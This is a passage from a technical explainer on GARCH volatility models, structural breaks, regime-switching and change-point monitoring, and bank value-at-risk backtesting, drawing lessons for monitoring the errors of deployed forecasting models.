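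Real data show the same pattern. Mikosch and Stărică studied 9,558 daily returns on the S&P 500, an index of American shares, from 1953 to 1990. They estimated a = 0.072 and b = 0.759 for the first three years, a sum of 0.831. For the whole period, they cite Bollerslev and Mikkelsen's estimate of 0.995 for the sum. The half-life of a burst is less than 4 trading days by the first estimate and 138 by the second. When Mikosch and Stărică started with 1,500 returns and refitted the model after every additional 100, the sum rose towards 1.

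Some shorter records show much lower persistence. Mikosch and Stărică cite estimates that range from 0.34 for the Swiss franc to 0.72 for the yen, based on hourly exchange rates over six and a half months of 1986. If shocks to daily volatility faded as slowly as the long records imply, hourly persistence should be very close to 1. Hourly data have complications such as busy and quiet times of day, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

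*Neglecting parameter changes in GARCH models* (2005) shows that the estimated sum converges to 1 when a model omits changes in its parameters, and that the bias is already large in samples of ordinary size. *Structural Change and long memory in the GARCH(1,1)-model* (Krämer and Tameze Azamo, 2006) shows that a change in the average error can have the same effect. So if the bike company fits a GARCH model to errors from before and after the fare cut, it may conclude that its forecaster's errors have very persistent volatility. *Structural change and spurious persistence in stochastic volatility* finds the same problem in models that give the variance its own random shocks. It also explains that persistence looks higher in longer samples because a longer record is more likely to contain a break.

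As Engle warned, a break can also produce a positive result in his test for clustering. For example, a record might contain 500 independent normal errors with variance 1, followed by 500 with variance 4. The squared errors would have a correlation of about 0.12 at every short lag, only because large ones are more common in the second half. The test statistic with one lag would be about 14, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

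Not everyone accepts that breaks explain most of the persistence in markets. The main rival explanation is *long memory*, in which shocks fade very slowly but the process itself never changes. Mikosch and Stărică concede that choosing between the two is often a matter of belief. They simulated a series that alternates between 0 and 1 and stays at each value for a random time, occasionally a very long one. The full series of 856 observations looks like one process with long memory, but someone who saw only 300 of them would more naturally infer a break. Similarly, the bike company could mistake its first summer for a break, but by the tenth it would recognize the change as seasonal.

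There is also evidence that some persistence is real. In *Persistence of stock return volatility in Canada*, Calvet Mulleras and Rahman fitted a GARCH model to Canadian data from 1976 to 1991. Even after allowing for three monetary regimes, they could not reject a persistence of 1 in one sub-period. The estimate fell substantially only after they adjusted the model further. *Choosing between persistent and stationary volatility* likewise leaves open the possibility that volatility is persistent, and even nonstationary, after accounting for structural change.

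In *Neglecting Parameter Changes in Autoregressive Models*, Hillebrand (2004) calls such models inadequate for research whenever one cannot rule out a change of parameters. This may be fair for studying what drives volatility, but it is too strict for a monitor. A model with a + b near 1 follows a lasting rise in noise better than one with a lower sum, and its forecast for tomorrow can be good even if its persistence is spurious. Its forecasts for next month are much less trustworthy. After an isolated shock, it would keep the intervals wide for months.

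An operator who finds persistence near 1 in an error log should fit the model separately to the first and second halves of the log. If persistence is well below 1 in each half and the implied long-run variances ω/(1 − a − b) differ, a break is the more likely explanation. This test needs a fairly long record, because the estimates from each half will be rough.

### Letting the variance switch between regimes

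One fix is to give the model more than one level of variance. James Hamilton introduced such models in 1989 to describe business cycles. At each step the process is in one of a few regimes, such as calm or turbulent. The regimes follow a *Markov chain*, which means the chance of moving to another regime depends only on the current one. Nobody observes the regime directly, so the model estimates the probability of each regime from the data.

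In *Autoregressive Conditional Heteroskedasticity and Changes in Regime*, Hamilton and Susmel (1994) applied the idea to stock volatility because ARCH models implied that volatility was very persistent but forecast it rather poorly. They suggested that extreme shocks, such as the crash of October 1987, differ from ordinary ones in their causes and in their effects on later volatility, in which case a single decay rate cannot describe both.

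Estima's *Hamilton Susmel JOE 1994* explains that the variance in Hamilton and Susmel's model is the product g(S_t) × h_t, where g(S_t) is a scale that depends on the current regime and h_t follows an ARCH rule. The model divides each past squared error by the scale of the regime in which it occurred before using it in that rule. An error of 4 therefore has less effect on h_t if it came from a turbulent spell than if it came from a calm one. The model uses ARCH rather than GARCH because a GARCH variance depends on the entire past, and with two regimes the number of possible histories doubles at every step.

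Mikosch and Stărică report that for weekly returns on the New York Stock Exchange from 1962 to 1987, an ordinary model gave a persistence of 0.96 and the switching model gave 0.4. About 12% of a shock's effect remains after a year at 0.96, while less than 3% remains after four weeks at 0.4. They also cite Cai's work on American Treasury bills from 1964 to 1991, where the ordinary estimate was 0.98. A model with switching variance gave a much lower figure, and its changes of regime were linked to the oil shock and a change in Federal Reserve policy.

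A simplified example shows how fast such a model reacts. Suppose that the errors are normally distributed, with a variance of 1 in the calm regime and 4 in the turbulent one, and no volatility clustering within either. Each day, a calm spell has a 1% chance of ending and a turbulent spell has a 4% chance, so turbulent spells last 25 days on average. This morning, the probability of being in the turbulent regime is 3%.

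An error of 4 is about 200 times as likely under turbulence as under calm. By Bayes' rule, it raises the probability of turbulence from 3% to 86%, and the forecast variance for tomorrow is about 3.5. An error of 3 would raise the probability to only 31%, and an error of 2 to 6.5%. The probability can also fall quickly. If five errors of 0.5 follow the error of 4, it drops back to 16%. When the variance has really risen to 4, the probability of turbulence reaches 50% after roughly four or five errors on average.

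This speed depends on having estimated the variance of 4 and the switching probabilities from earlier turbulent spells, so the model needs several of them in the record. A switching model also assumes that regimes recur. As long as the process can leave every regime, it is stationary over the long run and spends a fixed share of its time in each. The model therefore treats a distribution shift as a slower form of clustering. That suits a bike company with ten summers of data, but it doesn't help with a fare cut the company has never tried.

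### Testing whether the coefficients have changed

The alternative is to keep an ordinary GARCH model and test whether it still fits. Mikosch and Stărică (2004) did this with the S&P 500 in *Changes of Structure in Financial Time Series and the GARCH Model*. They fitted the model to the first three years of data, then moved a window of 125 trading days through the rest. Once a week they computed a statistic that compares the correlations between returns in the window with those the fitted model implies. In their simulations, unusually high values indicated that the long-run variance had risen.

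The model fitted to 1953–56 described the data well for roughly the first ten years. After that it failed repeatedly, mostly during recessions. The longest failure began in 1973, around the oil crisis, and lasted almost four years. When Mikosch and Stărică refitted the model every two months on the previous two years of data, the long-run variance it implied rose and fell in step with these failures. Frequent refitting may therefore be an adequate fix, though they say confirming this would take closer study.

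An example in their working paper shows that volatility was already rising before the crash of 19 October 1987, but it doesn't show that the test predicts crashes. They fitted the model to returns from January 1986 to June 1987 and then followed the statistic up to the crash. It passed its 75th percentile six weeks before the crash and stayed above it, and on the last trading day before the crash it was well above the 99th percentile. However, they chose this crash in hindsight, and a statistic exceeds its own 75th percentile a quarter of the time by chance.

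A moving window also raises a statistical problem. Someone who runs a 5% test every week will soon get a false alarm. *Sequential* methods set their thresholds so that the probability of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period stays near a chosen limit. Horváth and colleagues developed such a method for GARCH(1,1). It has four steps:

1. Fit the model to m past errors from a period in which the coefficients were stable.
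2. After each new error, calculate how much the fit would improve with a slightly different a or b. Statisticians call these slopes *scores*.
3. Add up the scores since monitoring began. If nothing has changed, the total wanders around zero. After a change, it drifts away.
4. Raise an alarm when the size of the total crosses a boundary that rises over time. If it has not crossed by the end of a fixed period, stop and, if necessary, start again.

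Each score is proportional to 1 − e²_t/σ²_t, so the method checks, with weights, whether the squared standardised residuals average 1. The weights let the method respond to the dynamics of the variance as well as its level.

In their simulations, Horváth and colleagues ran the monitor over 500 steps with the chance of a false alarm set at 5%. They kept ω at 0.10 and a at 0.18, and changed only b. The figures below show the percentage of runs that raised an alarm, for heavy-tailed errors and one of the boundaries they recommend.

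| Change | m = 500 | m = 1,000 | m = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 9.3 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| b rises from 0.80 to 0.90 at step 22 | 96.0 | 99.4 | 100 |
| b rises from 0.80 to 0.90 at step 250 | 71.7 | 84.3 | 96.7 |
| b falls from 0.80 to 0.60 at step 22 | 79.2 | 95.8 | 99.9 |
| b falls from 0.80 to 0.60 at step 250 | 25.0 | 41.2 | 70.5 |

These are very large changes. When b rises to 0.90, the variance grows without limit. When it falls to 0.60, the long-run variance drops from 5 to 0.45. Yet with 500 past errors to learn from, the monitor missed that elevenfold drop three times out of four when the drop came halfway through monitoring. Late changes are harder to detect because the running total already contains many errors from before the change, which is a good reason to restart the monitor regularly. Horváth and colleagues also offer a version that gives extra weight to the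 earliest steps, which detects immediate changes faster but loses much of its power against later ones.

They also tried the method on four stocks, and the time it took to detect a change varied widely. For Apple, they fitted the model to returns from 2016 to 2019 and began monitoring in January 2020. The alarm came on 31 July, months after the pandemic crash of February and March. For Middlefield Banc, a small American bank, it came on 8 May. For NTS Realty, a property company, it came on 4 September 2012, the first trading day after a proposal to take the company private. The change was so abrupt that the monitor needed only one new return. No one knows exactly when the coefficients for Apple and Middlefield changed, so those delays are approximate, but several weeks seems typical of a less abrupt change.

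The alarm doesn't distinguish between kinds of change. Apple's persistence rose from 0.88 to 0.99, and a further test found that its returns were still stationary. Middlefield's rose from 0.76 to just over 1, and the same test could not confirm that its returns were stationary. Horváth and colleagues focus on a and b because nobody can estimate ω reliably when volatility is exploding. Their monitor would probably react to a lasting rise in noise that changed only ω, since the squared standardised residuals would average more than 1. But their simulations don't cover that case, which may be the most common one for a deployed forecaster.

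After an incident, reviewers can use tests that search the whole record for a period with different coefficients. Richter, Wang and Wu (2023), in *Testing for parameter change epochs in GARCH time series*, developed one that considers all possible start and end dates. They also fitted GARCH(1,1) to Bitcoin returns over moving windows of 200 observations, and the estimated sum a + b repeatedly exceeded 1. Windows that short give noisy estimates, so some of the values above 1 could be due to chance, which is why a formal test is useful.

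A system that produces one outcome a day takes almost three years to collect 1,000 errors, and the method assumes that nothing changed in that time. A system that makes thousands of predictions a day collects that many errors quickly, but many of them share a cause, such as the same storm, so they are not separate pieces of evidence.

### Different causes fade at different speeds

Economists still disagree about why market volatility clusters. Richter and colleagues list sentiment, bubbles, uncertainty and changing attitudes to risk as possible causes, but say their test cannot identify which is responsible. Horváth and colleagues mention another possible cause, speculative trading that is disconnected from an asset's underlying value.

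Feedback among traders may partly explain volatility clustering. When a price falls sharply, people who bought with borrowed money may have to sell. Firms that tie their risk limits to recent volatility may sell too, and these sales move the price again. In this account, a large price change today helps cause large changes tomorrow, much as the term a·e²_(t−1) suggests. The process tends to die out because forced sellers eventually run out of assets to sell.

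A deployed model's errors usually arise differently. If a model badly misforecasts bike rentals on both Monday and Tuesday, the two errors come from something outside the model, such as a heatwave, and the first does not cause the second. Monday's error is useful only as a clue that the heatwave has begun. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (Poudel, 2026) gives other examples of outside changes: clinical risk models face disease cycles and new treatments, intrusion detectors face alternating periods of normal traffic and attack, and autonomous vehicles face changes in weather, traffic and light.

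These causes last for different lengths of time. A heatwave lasts days, and a flu season lasts months. A faulty sensor or a software update that changes the units of an input will keep producing errors until somebody fixes it, and a new treatment may permanently change a hospital's mix of patients. A GARCH model fitted to a mixture of such episodes gives one average half-life, which may be wrong for every one of them. An operator cannot identify the cause from the record of errors alone, but often can with a log of software releases or a weather forecast.

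Feedback does occur in some AI systems. If a lender's model overestimates a group's risk and the lender stops lending to that group, it gets no new repayment data to correct the mistake. This kind of feedback hides errors instead of producing bursts of them, so GARCH would not detect it.

### Regimes that have not happened yet

Every repair so far relies on data from after the change, or on earlier examples of it. Poudel asks what one can say beforehand. In his model, the world is either calm or in crisis and moves between the two as a Markov chain. Let π be the share of crisis data in training, p the chance that a crisis begins at the next step, and R₀ and R₁ the model's error rates in calm and crisis. If the world is calm now, the expected error rate at the next step differs from the rate in training by exactly

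(p − π) × (R₁ − R₀).

Suppose that a model is wrong 5% of the time in calm and 30% of the time in a crisis, that 2% of its training data came from crises, and that the chance of a crisis is now 10%. Its error rate will be 2 percentage points higher than in training (0.08 × 0.25). There would be no difference if 10% of the training data had come from crises, or if the model were as accurate in a crisis as in calm. The harmless change of inputs is an example of the second case.

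If the training data contain no crisis, π is zero and nobody has measured R₁. Poudel proves that no learning method can then avoid some extra error in the worst case. The proof uses two possible worlds that are identical in calm periods but have different crises. Calm data are the same in both, so a model trained on them that suits one crisis will fail in the other. The unavoidable error is proportional to the chance of a crisis multiplied by a measure of how different the crisis is, and more calm data does not reduce it.

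The chance of a crisis is also hard to estimate. If each day carries the same independent risk, a record of 1,000 calm days rules out, with 95% confidence, only risks above 0.3% a day. A daily risk of 0.3% implies a 66% chance of at least one crisis in the following year, so an operator with almost three years of good results could still be more likely than not to face a new regime in that time.

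Poudel tested the theory on ten stock indices from 2000 to 2025. He trained five kinds of model on eight years of data to predict whether an index would rise or fall the next day, then evaluated them on the following two years. He calculated a penalty from how much the proportion of crisis days changed between the two periods. The penalty had a rank correlation of 0.729 with the change in the models' error rates when he used the actual proportion from the evaluation period, but only 0.084, which was not statistically significant, when he used only information from the training period.

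The contrast is probably less stark than it looks. The change in the share of crisis days enters both the penalty and the calculated change in error rates, so some of the correlation seen in hindsight is automatic. The estimate from training data uses the chance that a crisis begins the next day, which is a poor proxy for the share of crisis days over two years. A closer proxy might perform somewhat better. Still, the result is consistent with that of Horváth and colleagues' monitor, which detected most changes only after they had produced data.

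Once the training data include crises, Poudel's worst-case error shrinks as the record grows, but it depends on the number of roughly independent stretches of data rather than the number of days. With a 1% daily chance of entering a crisis and a 4% chance of leaving one, his formula divides 1,000 days into only five such stretches.

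## How GARCH fared as a check on banks' risk models

In the late 1990s, outsiders could barely inspect the risk models of the largest American banks. A bank's portfolio might contain tens of thousands of positions, exposed to several thousand interest rates, exchange rates and prices. Every evening the model produced one estimate of how much the bank could lose the next day. Two economists compared those estimates with the forecasts of a GARCH model whose only input was the bank's daily profit and loss. Their comparison is probably the closest precedent for monitoring a deployed AI system from outside. Regulators had also set penalties for failing a simple check, so there is a record of what they did when many models failed at once.

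### Value at risk and two ways to test it

A bank's *value at risk* (VaR) is a loss that the bank should exceed over a given period only with a stated small probability. Regulators' tests of bank-wide models use a one-day period and a 1% probability. If the VaR is $50 million, the bank should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. A day when it does is an *exceedance*.

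VaR is a one-sided prediction interval with a miss rate α of 1%. If daily profits are normally distributed, it equals 2.33 forecast standard deviations minus the expected profit. A bank that underestimates tomorrow's volatility will underestimate its VaR by about the same proportion.

The obvious test is to count the exceedances. Kupiec's version asks how much better the data fit the observed rate of exceedances than the promised one. With x exceedances in n days, the likelihood of a rate q is

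L(q) = (1 − q)^(n−x) · q^x,

and the test statistic is 2 × [ln L(x/n) − ln L(α)]. In large samples a value above 3.84 rejects the promised rate at the 5% level. Over 500 days a correct model should average five exceedances, but the test accepts anything from two to nine. A model that fails almost twice as often as it should can pass.

Christoffersen added a test for clustering. If a model adapts properly to changing volatility, an exceedance today should not make one tomorrow more likely. The test estimates the chance of an exceedance separately for days that follow one and days that don't, then checks whether the two estimates differ by more than luck. It only considers consecutive days, so a model with an exceedance every Monday for two months would pass. A later test by Christoffersen and Pelletier uses the gaps between exceedances instead. If exceedances are independent, the chance of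 a new one is the same however long ago the last one occurred. If they cluster, that chance falls with each day that passes without another.

### Six banks and the Russian default

For *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001) obtained the daily VaR figures and trading results that six large American banks already kept for their regulators. The records mostly cover January 1998 to March 2000. To protect confidentiality, the study divides each bank's results by their standard deviation over the whole period, so the amounts below are in standard deviations.

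On average the banks were too cautious. Their losses exceeded VaR on 16 of 3,640 bank-days, when correct models would have led to about 36. One bank's losses never exceeded its VaR, which averaged more than three times the loss the bank exceeded on 1% of days.

However, 14 of the 16 exceedances came between August and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt. In those three months the banks' losses exceeded their VaR on 3.6% of days. In the rest of the period they did so twice in 3,255 bank-days. The banks' overall record looks better than required, but the exceedances are concentrated in one short period, which is a more extreme form of the fault in the bike company's intervals.

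Berkowitz and O'Brien then fitted a GARCH(1,1) model to each bank's profit and loss, with a simple time-series model for the expected profit. They updated the coefficients daily and set the VaR at 2.33 forecast standard deviations below the expected profit. The GARCH model used no data on what the bank owned, so one would expect it to do worse than the bank's own model.

The GARCH model did at least as well as the banks' own models. Losses exceeded its value-at-risk (VaR) about 1% of the time on average, even though its VaR averaged less than half the banks' own. In August to October 1998, the GARCH VaR was 80 to 250% higher than in the preceding three months for four of the five banks that had exceedances. The changes in the banks' own VaR ranged from a 20% decrease to a 30% increase.

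During the crisis, GARCH had more exceedances than the banks, 20 against 14, because it started from much lower VaR figures. But its exceedances were mostly smaller, and losses in excess of VaR over the three months totaled about 35 units for GARCH and 37 for the banks. Since VaR helps determine how much capital a bank must hold, GARCH provided similar protection at a lower cost. In a supplement with data up to late 2000, the GARCH figures tracked the size of daily surprises better than the banks' own figures at five of the six banks.

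The formal tests hardly separated the banks' models from GARCH. Each approach failed Christoffersen's clustering test at two banks. One of these failures shows how little evidence such tests are often based on. The third bank had three exceedances in 585 days, and its published statistic of 7.11, well above the critical value of 3.84, matches the result if two of the three fell on consecutive days. If those two had been one day further apart, the bank would have passed.

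GARCH also had trouble with the crisis. At four banks the fitted coefficients jumped as the crisis entered the sample, and a + b briefly reached 1 before falling again. With 1998 left out, the sum stayed below 1 at every bank. Berkowitz and O'Brien read this as a sign of regime changes that a standard GARCH model cannot represent, which is again the problem of structural breaks. The forecasts for the first 165 days, which end in mid-August 1998 for most banks, also used coefficients fitted to those same days, so the calm starting point for the 80 to 250% rise was partly an in-sample fit.

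The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the banks. Regulators required their VaR to reflect at least a year of market history, which kept it from reacting quickly. They also made banks add up separate VaR figures for the main categories of risk, as if every category would have its worst day at once. And the reported profits included fees, which the banks' models left out but GARCH picked up through the average profit. So the study shows that a simple outer model could reveal faults in the figures banks reported, but it leaves open whether the banks' modellers could have done better under different rules.

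### Five banks in the financial crisis

O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, repeated the exercise with five large banks and a much bigger crisis, which they date from June 2007. Three of the banks used plain *historical simulation*, which calculates how each day's market moves from the past few years would affect today's portfolio and sets the VaR from the worst 1% of the results. Banks in the study used between one and five years of history, and new market data took about a month on average to enter the calculation.

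The GARCH model used a rolling two-year record of each bank's profit and loss, and forecast only days outside that record. The figures below are the percentage of days with an exceedance. The target is 1%.

| Bank | Before the crisis: bank's VaR | Before the crisis: GARCH | In the crisis: bank's VaR | In the crisis: GARCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 10.0 | 3.4 |
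| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| 5 | – | – | 2.7 | 3.1 |

GARCH's exceedances were close to the target before the crisis and about three times the target during it. In the crisis, GARCH still had fewer exceedances than the banks' own models at four of the five banks, and far fewer at banks 2 and 4, whose own VaR figures barely moved. At bank 5 it did slightly worse than the bank's model. Both approaches failed the count test at every bank in the crisis.

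GARCH did clearly better than the banks' own models on clustering. During the crisis, its exceedances failed the consecutive-day test only at bank 4 and passed the test based on gaps between exceedances at every bank. The banks' own figures failed both tests at three banks. Bank 2's figures passed both, even though it had an exceedance on one day in ten, because its VaR was too low throughout the crisis and the exceedances were spread fairly evenly. Over the whole sample, which includes the quiet years, every bank failed. A clustering test can therefore miss a model that has become uniformly bad if the test period starts after the model got worse.

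The difference in speed explains most of this. O'Brien and Szerszen separated the fast movements in each series, those that completed a cycle within about three months, from the slow ones. During the crisis, fast movements made up 80 to 98% of the variation in the size of daily profits and losses, 32 to 90% of the variation in the GARCH figures, and only 10 to 22% of the variation in the banks' VaR.

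GARCH's speed was also a weakness. At banks 2 and 4, the worst losses exceeded VaR by more than 20 standard deviations, measured over the bank's full record. With the coefficients from the earlier worked example, an error of 25 would raise the forecast standard deviation from 1 to about 8 the next day, and the excess variance would take 13.5 days to halve. If the loss was a one-off, the forecasts would be far too high for weeks. O'Brien and Szerszen found this pattern during the crisis, when higher GARCH forecasts tended to overshoot by more. The correlations between the forecast and its later error ranged from −0.31 to −0.79. Their measure automatically produces some negative correlation, but before the crisis the correlations were between −0.15 and +0.05.

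Replacing the normal distribution in GARCH with the heavier-tailed Student's t helped at banks 1, 3 and 5, where the crisis exceedance rates fell to between 1.7 and 2.8%. It made results worse at banks 2 and 4, and bank 2's rate rose from 3.4 to 7.1%. The fitted model treated the enormous losses as rare draws from a very heavy tail, so its volatility forecast hardly rose after them. An operator who switches to heavy tails should therefore check that the forecast still responds to bad days.

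The banks' slow figures did better on another measure, their correlation with the size of the next day's profit or loss. A model can do well on this measure by identifying which days are riskier, even if it gets the level of risk wrong. During the crisis, the correlation at bank 5 was 0.39 for the bank's own VaR and 0.30 for GARCH. At bank 3 it was 0.16 for the bank's VaR and 0.08 for GARCH. GARCH was slightly ahead at bank 1, and neither approach had any real predictive power at banks 2 and 4. Before the crisis, the banks' VaR had the higher correlation at three of the four banks with enough data.

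### The two models had different information

A bank's model calculates VaR from the bank's current portfolio, so if traders sell half of a risky portfolio on Tuesday afternoon, the VaR for Wednesday falls at once. The GARCH forecast doesn't change, because it uses only the past profits and losses on the bank's portfolios. But if markets become more volatile while the portfolio stays the same, GARCH reacts the next morning, whereas a model that gives equal weight to three years of market history hardly reacts.

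Neither GARCH nor the banks' models should therefore simply replace the other. O'Brien and Szerszen suggest combining them by calculating what today's portfolio would have earned on each past day, then fitting GARCH to that artificial record. Berkowitz and O'Brien had suggested something similar. Neither study tests the idea, and O'Brien and Szerszen add that any model of total profit is of limited use for finding which positions are causing the trouble.

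The bike company's forecaster also has information that its error record lacks, such as the date of a festival. The company could keep the forecaster's stated standard deviation and use GARCH only to correct it. Suppose the forecaster states a standard deviation of 900 rentals for the festival Saturday, and a GARCH model fitted to recent standardised residuals forecasts a standard deviation of 1.3, instead of the 1 expected if the forecaster's stated standard deviations were accurate. The corrected figure is 1,170 rentals, which accounts for both the festival and the forecaster's recent understatement of its uncertainty.

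### From a count to a penalty

Banking regulators adopted a count of the days when a bank's loss exceeded its VaR, rather than GARCH, as their check. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards that national regulators write into law, introduced the count in 1996. The current text, *Internal models approach*, sorts banks into three zones based on their count over the last 250 trading days.

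| Zone | Exceedances in 250 days | Multiplier on required capital |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | rises with each further exceedance, from 1.70 to 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

The American rules in force during the pandemic used the same three bands with higher multipliers, from 3.00 in the green zone to 4.00 in the red. In the red zone, the supervisor automatically raised the multiplier and could forbid the bank to use the model. Banks had to document and explain every exceedance in any zone. Any day with a missing VaR or result counted as an exceedance. Designers of AI monitors might copy this last rule, since it removes the incentive to discard unfavorable data.

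One can work out how often the count accuses a correct model. If each day has an independent 1% chance of an exceedance, the probability of exactly x in 250 days is

C(250, x) × 0.01^x × 0.99^(250−x),

where C(250, x) is the number of ways to choose x days out of 250. For zero to four exceedances this gives 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. They add up to 89.2%, so a correct model has five or more with a probability of about 11%. Ten or more has a probability of about 0.03%.

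An 11% false-alarm rate may be tolerable for one bank whose supervisor asks questions before acting, but it becomes a burden for someone monitoring many models. With six correct and independent models, there is about a 50% chance that at least one has left the green zone. An operator with 100 correct models would be investigating about 11 of them at any time.

Requiring more exceedances before rejecting a model would let more bad models through. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* calculates that a model with a true exceedance rate of 2%, twice the permitted rate, stays in the green zone 43.9% of the time. At a rate of 3%, it does so 12.8% of the time. The Committee says it has an amber zone because no single threshold makes it rare both to reject good models and to accept bad ones. In this zone, which covers five to nine exceedances, the supervisor presumes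 that the model has a problem, more strongly as the number rises, and should ask the bank for more information before acting.

Counting exceedances is also a slow way to detect a failing model. Starting from a clean record, a model whose exceedance rate jumps to 4%, like bank 1's in the financial crisis, takes 125 trading days on average, or half a year, to accumulate five exceedances. This is partly because a 1% miss rate makes exceedances rare. The bike company's 80% intervals should miss 50 times in 250 days, compared with 2.5 times at a 1% rate, so the company would learn much more from a record of the same length. Berkowitz and O'Brien similarly complained that they could have learned far more from their own data if banks had recorded a forecast of the whole distribution instead of one point in its tail.

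The arithmetic assumes that exceedances are independent from day to day. A model with an exceedance rate of 3% in one year out of five and 0.5% in the others also averages 1%, but it would leave the green zone in about 18% of years instead of 11%, almost always in the year with the 3% rate. The count can therefore detect clustering if the high rate lasts for the full 250 days, but it ignores the order of exceedances within that period. A bank with four exceedances in one week and no others would still be in the green zone.

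Counting exceedances also ignores models that are too cautious. Of Berkowitz and O'Brien's six banks, one had five exceedances in the 1998 crisis and none of the others had more than three. The count would have singled out only that bank, yet Berkowitz and O'Brien place it among the three with more experienced modellers and better models. The bank with no exceedances had a VaR that was nearly useless as a measure of its risk. If a monitor penalises only misses, an AI developer could pass by making the stated uncertainty intervals enormous. Tracking the width of the intervals as well would remedy this.

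### When every model failed at once

In March 2020 the pandemic produced exceedances at almost every large bank. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) uses confidential records from 25 American banks. The nine most important had 57 exceedances in the first quarter, an average of 6.3 each, when correct models would have had fewer than one. The rules would have raised the banks' multipliers, adding $3.3 billion to the industry's capital requirements, about 9% of the total for market risk.

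Regulators had to decide whether the banks' models were bad or the markets were extraordinary. Abboud and colleagues, all Federal Reserve staff, used GARCH as a control. They built a simple portfolio of equal parts American shares, government bonds and corporate bonds, and calculated how many exceedances various models would have produced for it in the same quarter.

| Model | Exceedances |
|---|---|
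| GARCH(1,1), coefficients updated daily or every two weeks | 6 |
| GARCH(1,1), coefficients fixed at their 2019 values | 9 |
| Historical simulation | 9 |
| GARCH(1,1), 2019 coefficients and data a week late | 11 |

The best GARCH model had about as many exceedances as the average large bank, and Abboud and colleagues concluded that market conditions were mainly responsible. The comparison is suggestive, but the banks' portfolios were far more complicated than the test portfolio. Banks also tend to set their VaR high, as they acknowledge, so a bank could match GARCH's count with a model that reacted much more slowly.

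The differences within the table are more useful to someone running a monitor. GARCH was the worst model of all when its data arrived a week late. With its coefficients frozen, it lost its whole advantage over historical simulation, which is direct evidence against the premise that a fitted rule stays valid when conditions change. The estimate of a, the weight on the last squared error, rose from 0.29 on 6 March to 0.39 three weeks later, and the sum a + b rose from 0.87 to almost 1. The standard errors of a were 0.07 and 0.11, so part of its rise may be noise, but the frozen model's three extra exceedances also suggest that the coefficients changed.

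American regulators first let banks keep their end-of-2019 multipliers until 30 September 2020. They then deleted every exceedance between 6 and 27 March from the record, but kept those outside that window because a manual inspection traced most of them to month-end adjustments or risks specific to one bank.

Other supervisors responded differently. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) let banks offset the increase by reducing another capital requirement (*Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach*, 2020), then ended this relief on 30 September (*Update to the temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions*, 2020). The European Central Bank temporarily lowered the part of the multiplier that supervisors set by judgement (*ECB Banking Supervision provides temporary relief for capital requirements for market risk*, 2020, republished by Malta's financial regulator).

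The argument for relief was that the penalty would come at the worst time. Banks that had just made losses would need more capital and might respond by lending and trading less, which would deepen the crisis. An automatic response to a failing AI system can also be badly timed. For example, a hospital that switches off its triage model after a run of errors may do so when it has the fewest staff to replace it.

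The reasoning behind the relief is more objectionable than the relief itself. Whether other models would have failed too is relevant to blaming the bank, but it doesn't make the bank's VaR figures for late March any more reliable. Anyone who had to act on those figures needed to know that they were too low. An operator should keep the flag up as long as the errors exceed the stated uncertainty, and use the comparison with a benchmark only to decide what to do next, such as whether to retrain the model or wait.

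The exceedances of March 2020 also differed from banks' actual losses. American rules compare VaR with a *hypothetical* result, which is what the bank would have made or lost had it held the previous evening's portfolio unchanged all day. By that measure the banks lost heavily. But their traders bought and sold through the day in very busy markets, and the largest banks' actual trading results were positive. The hypothetical measure is the right one for testing the model, because the model forecasts only the risk of the portfolio it was given. Even in finance, though, where the outcome is money, the error a monitor measures can differ from the harm somebody suffers.

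### The rules now, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026

The current Basel text has a provision for events like March 2020. It states that accurate models at several banks may, "on very rare occasions", produce many exceedances together, for instance after a "major regime shift". A supervisor may then let trading desks keep using their models, provided the desks adapt the models to the new conditions as quickly as practicable. The text reserves this for extraordinary, systemic circumstances but doesn't specify how many banks or exceedances would qualify.

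Each trading desk now also has its own test, and it must switch to the regulators' standard formula if it has more than 12 exceedances of its 1% VaR in a year, or more than 30 of its 2.5% VaR. The VaR in that test must weight each day of the last 12 months equally, and the Basel Committee explicitly forbids rescaling returns for volatility in a way that shortens this period. A desk may therefore run a GARCH forecast alongside the official figure but cannot submit it, because GARCH gives extra weight to the latest errors. The rule makes banks' figures comparable, but it also makes the official check slow to react.

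Some large jurisdictions are still settling their versions of these standards. American agencies issued a revised proposal in March 2026 (summarised by the law firm Debevoise, 2026), but it set no deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). The European Commission plans to start work on permanent changes of its own later in the year (Wilkes, 2026, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*).

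The older count went through another shock in the second quarter of 2025, when American banks had 34 exceedances after President Trump announced new tariffs. Risk.net's *US banks notch most VAR overshoots since pandemic* reports that this was the highest number since the first quarter of 2020, when they had 207. European banks had exceedances too. *BNPP, Deutsche among EU banks hit by VAR breaches in April* reports that Deutsche Bank had two that month, which brought its 250-day count to four, one short of the amber zone.

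At least one American bank incurred the penalty this time. JP Morgan's multiplier rose to 3.5, the value for six exceedances, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty*. People familiar with the bank, quoted in the article, say the increase was automatic, and the published scale supports them, although the article presents it as a crackdown by the Federal Reserve. The bank's trading business was very profitable, with revenue averaging $139 million a day that quarter, but the penalty was not a mistake, because the count of exceedances measures whether the bank understood its risk.

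Goldman Sachs followed with three exceedances in a first quarter, apparently that of 2026, and its multiplier went above 3 for the first time in more than a decade, Risk.net reports in *Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches*. Global Trading counted two exceedances for the bank in the tariff quarter, which brings the total to five, where the amber zone begins. A bank with a correct model would reach five about one year in nine, by the binomial calculation.

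## Learned forecasters that predict their own uncertainty

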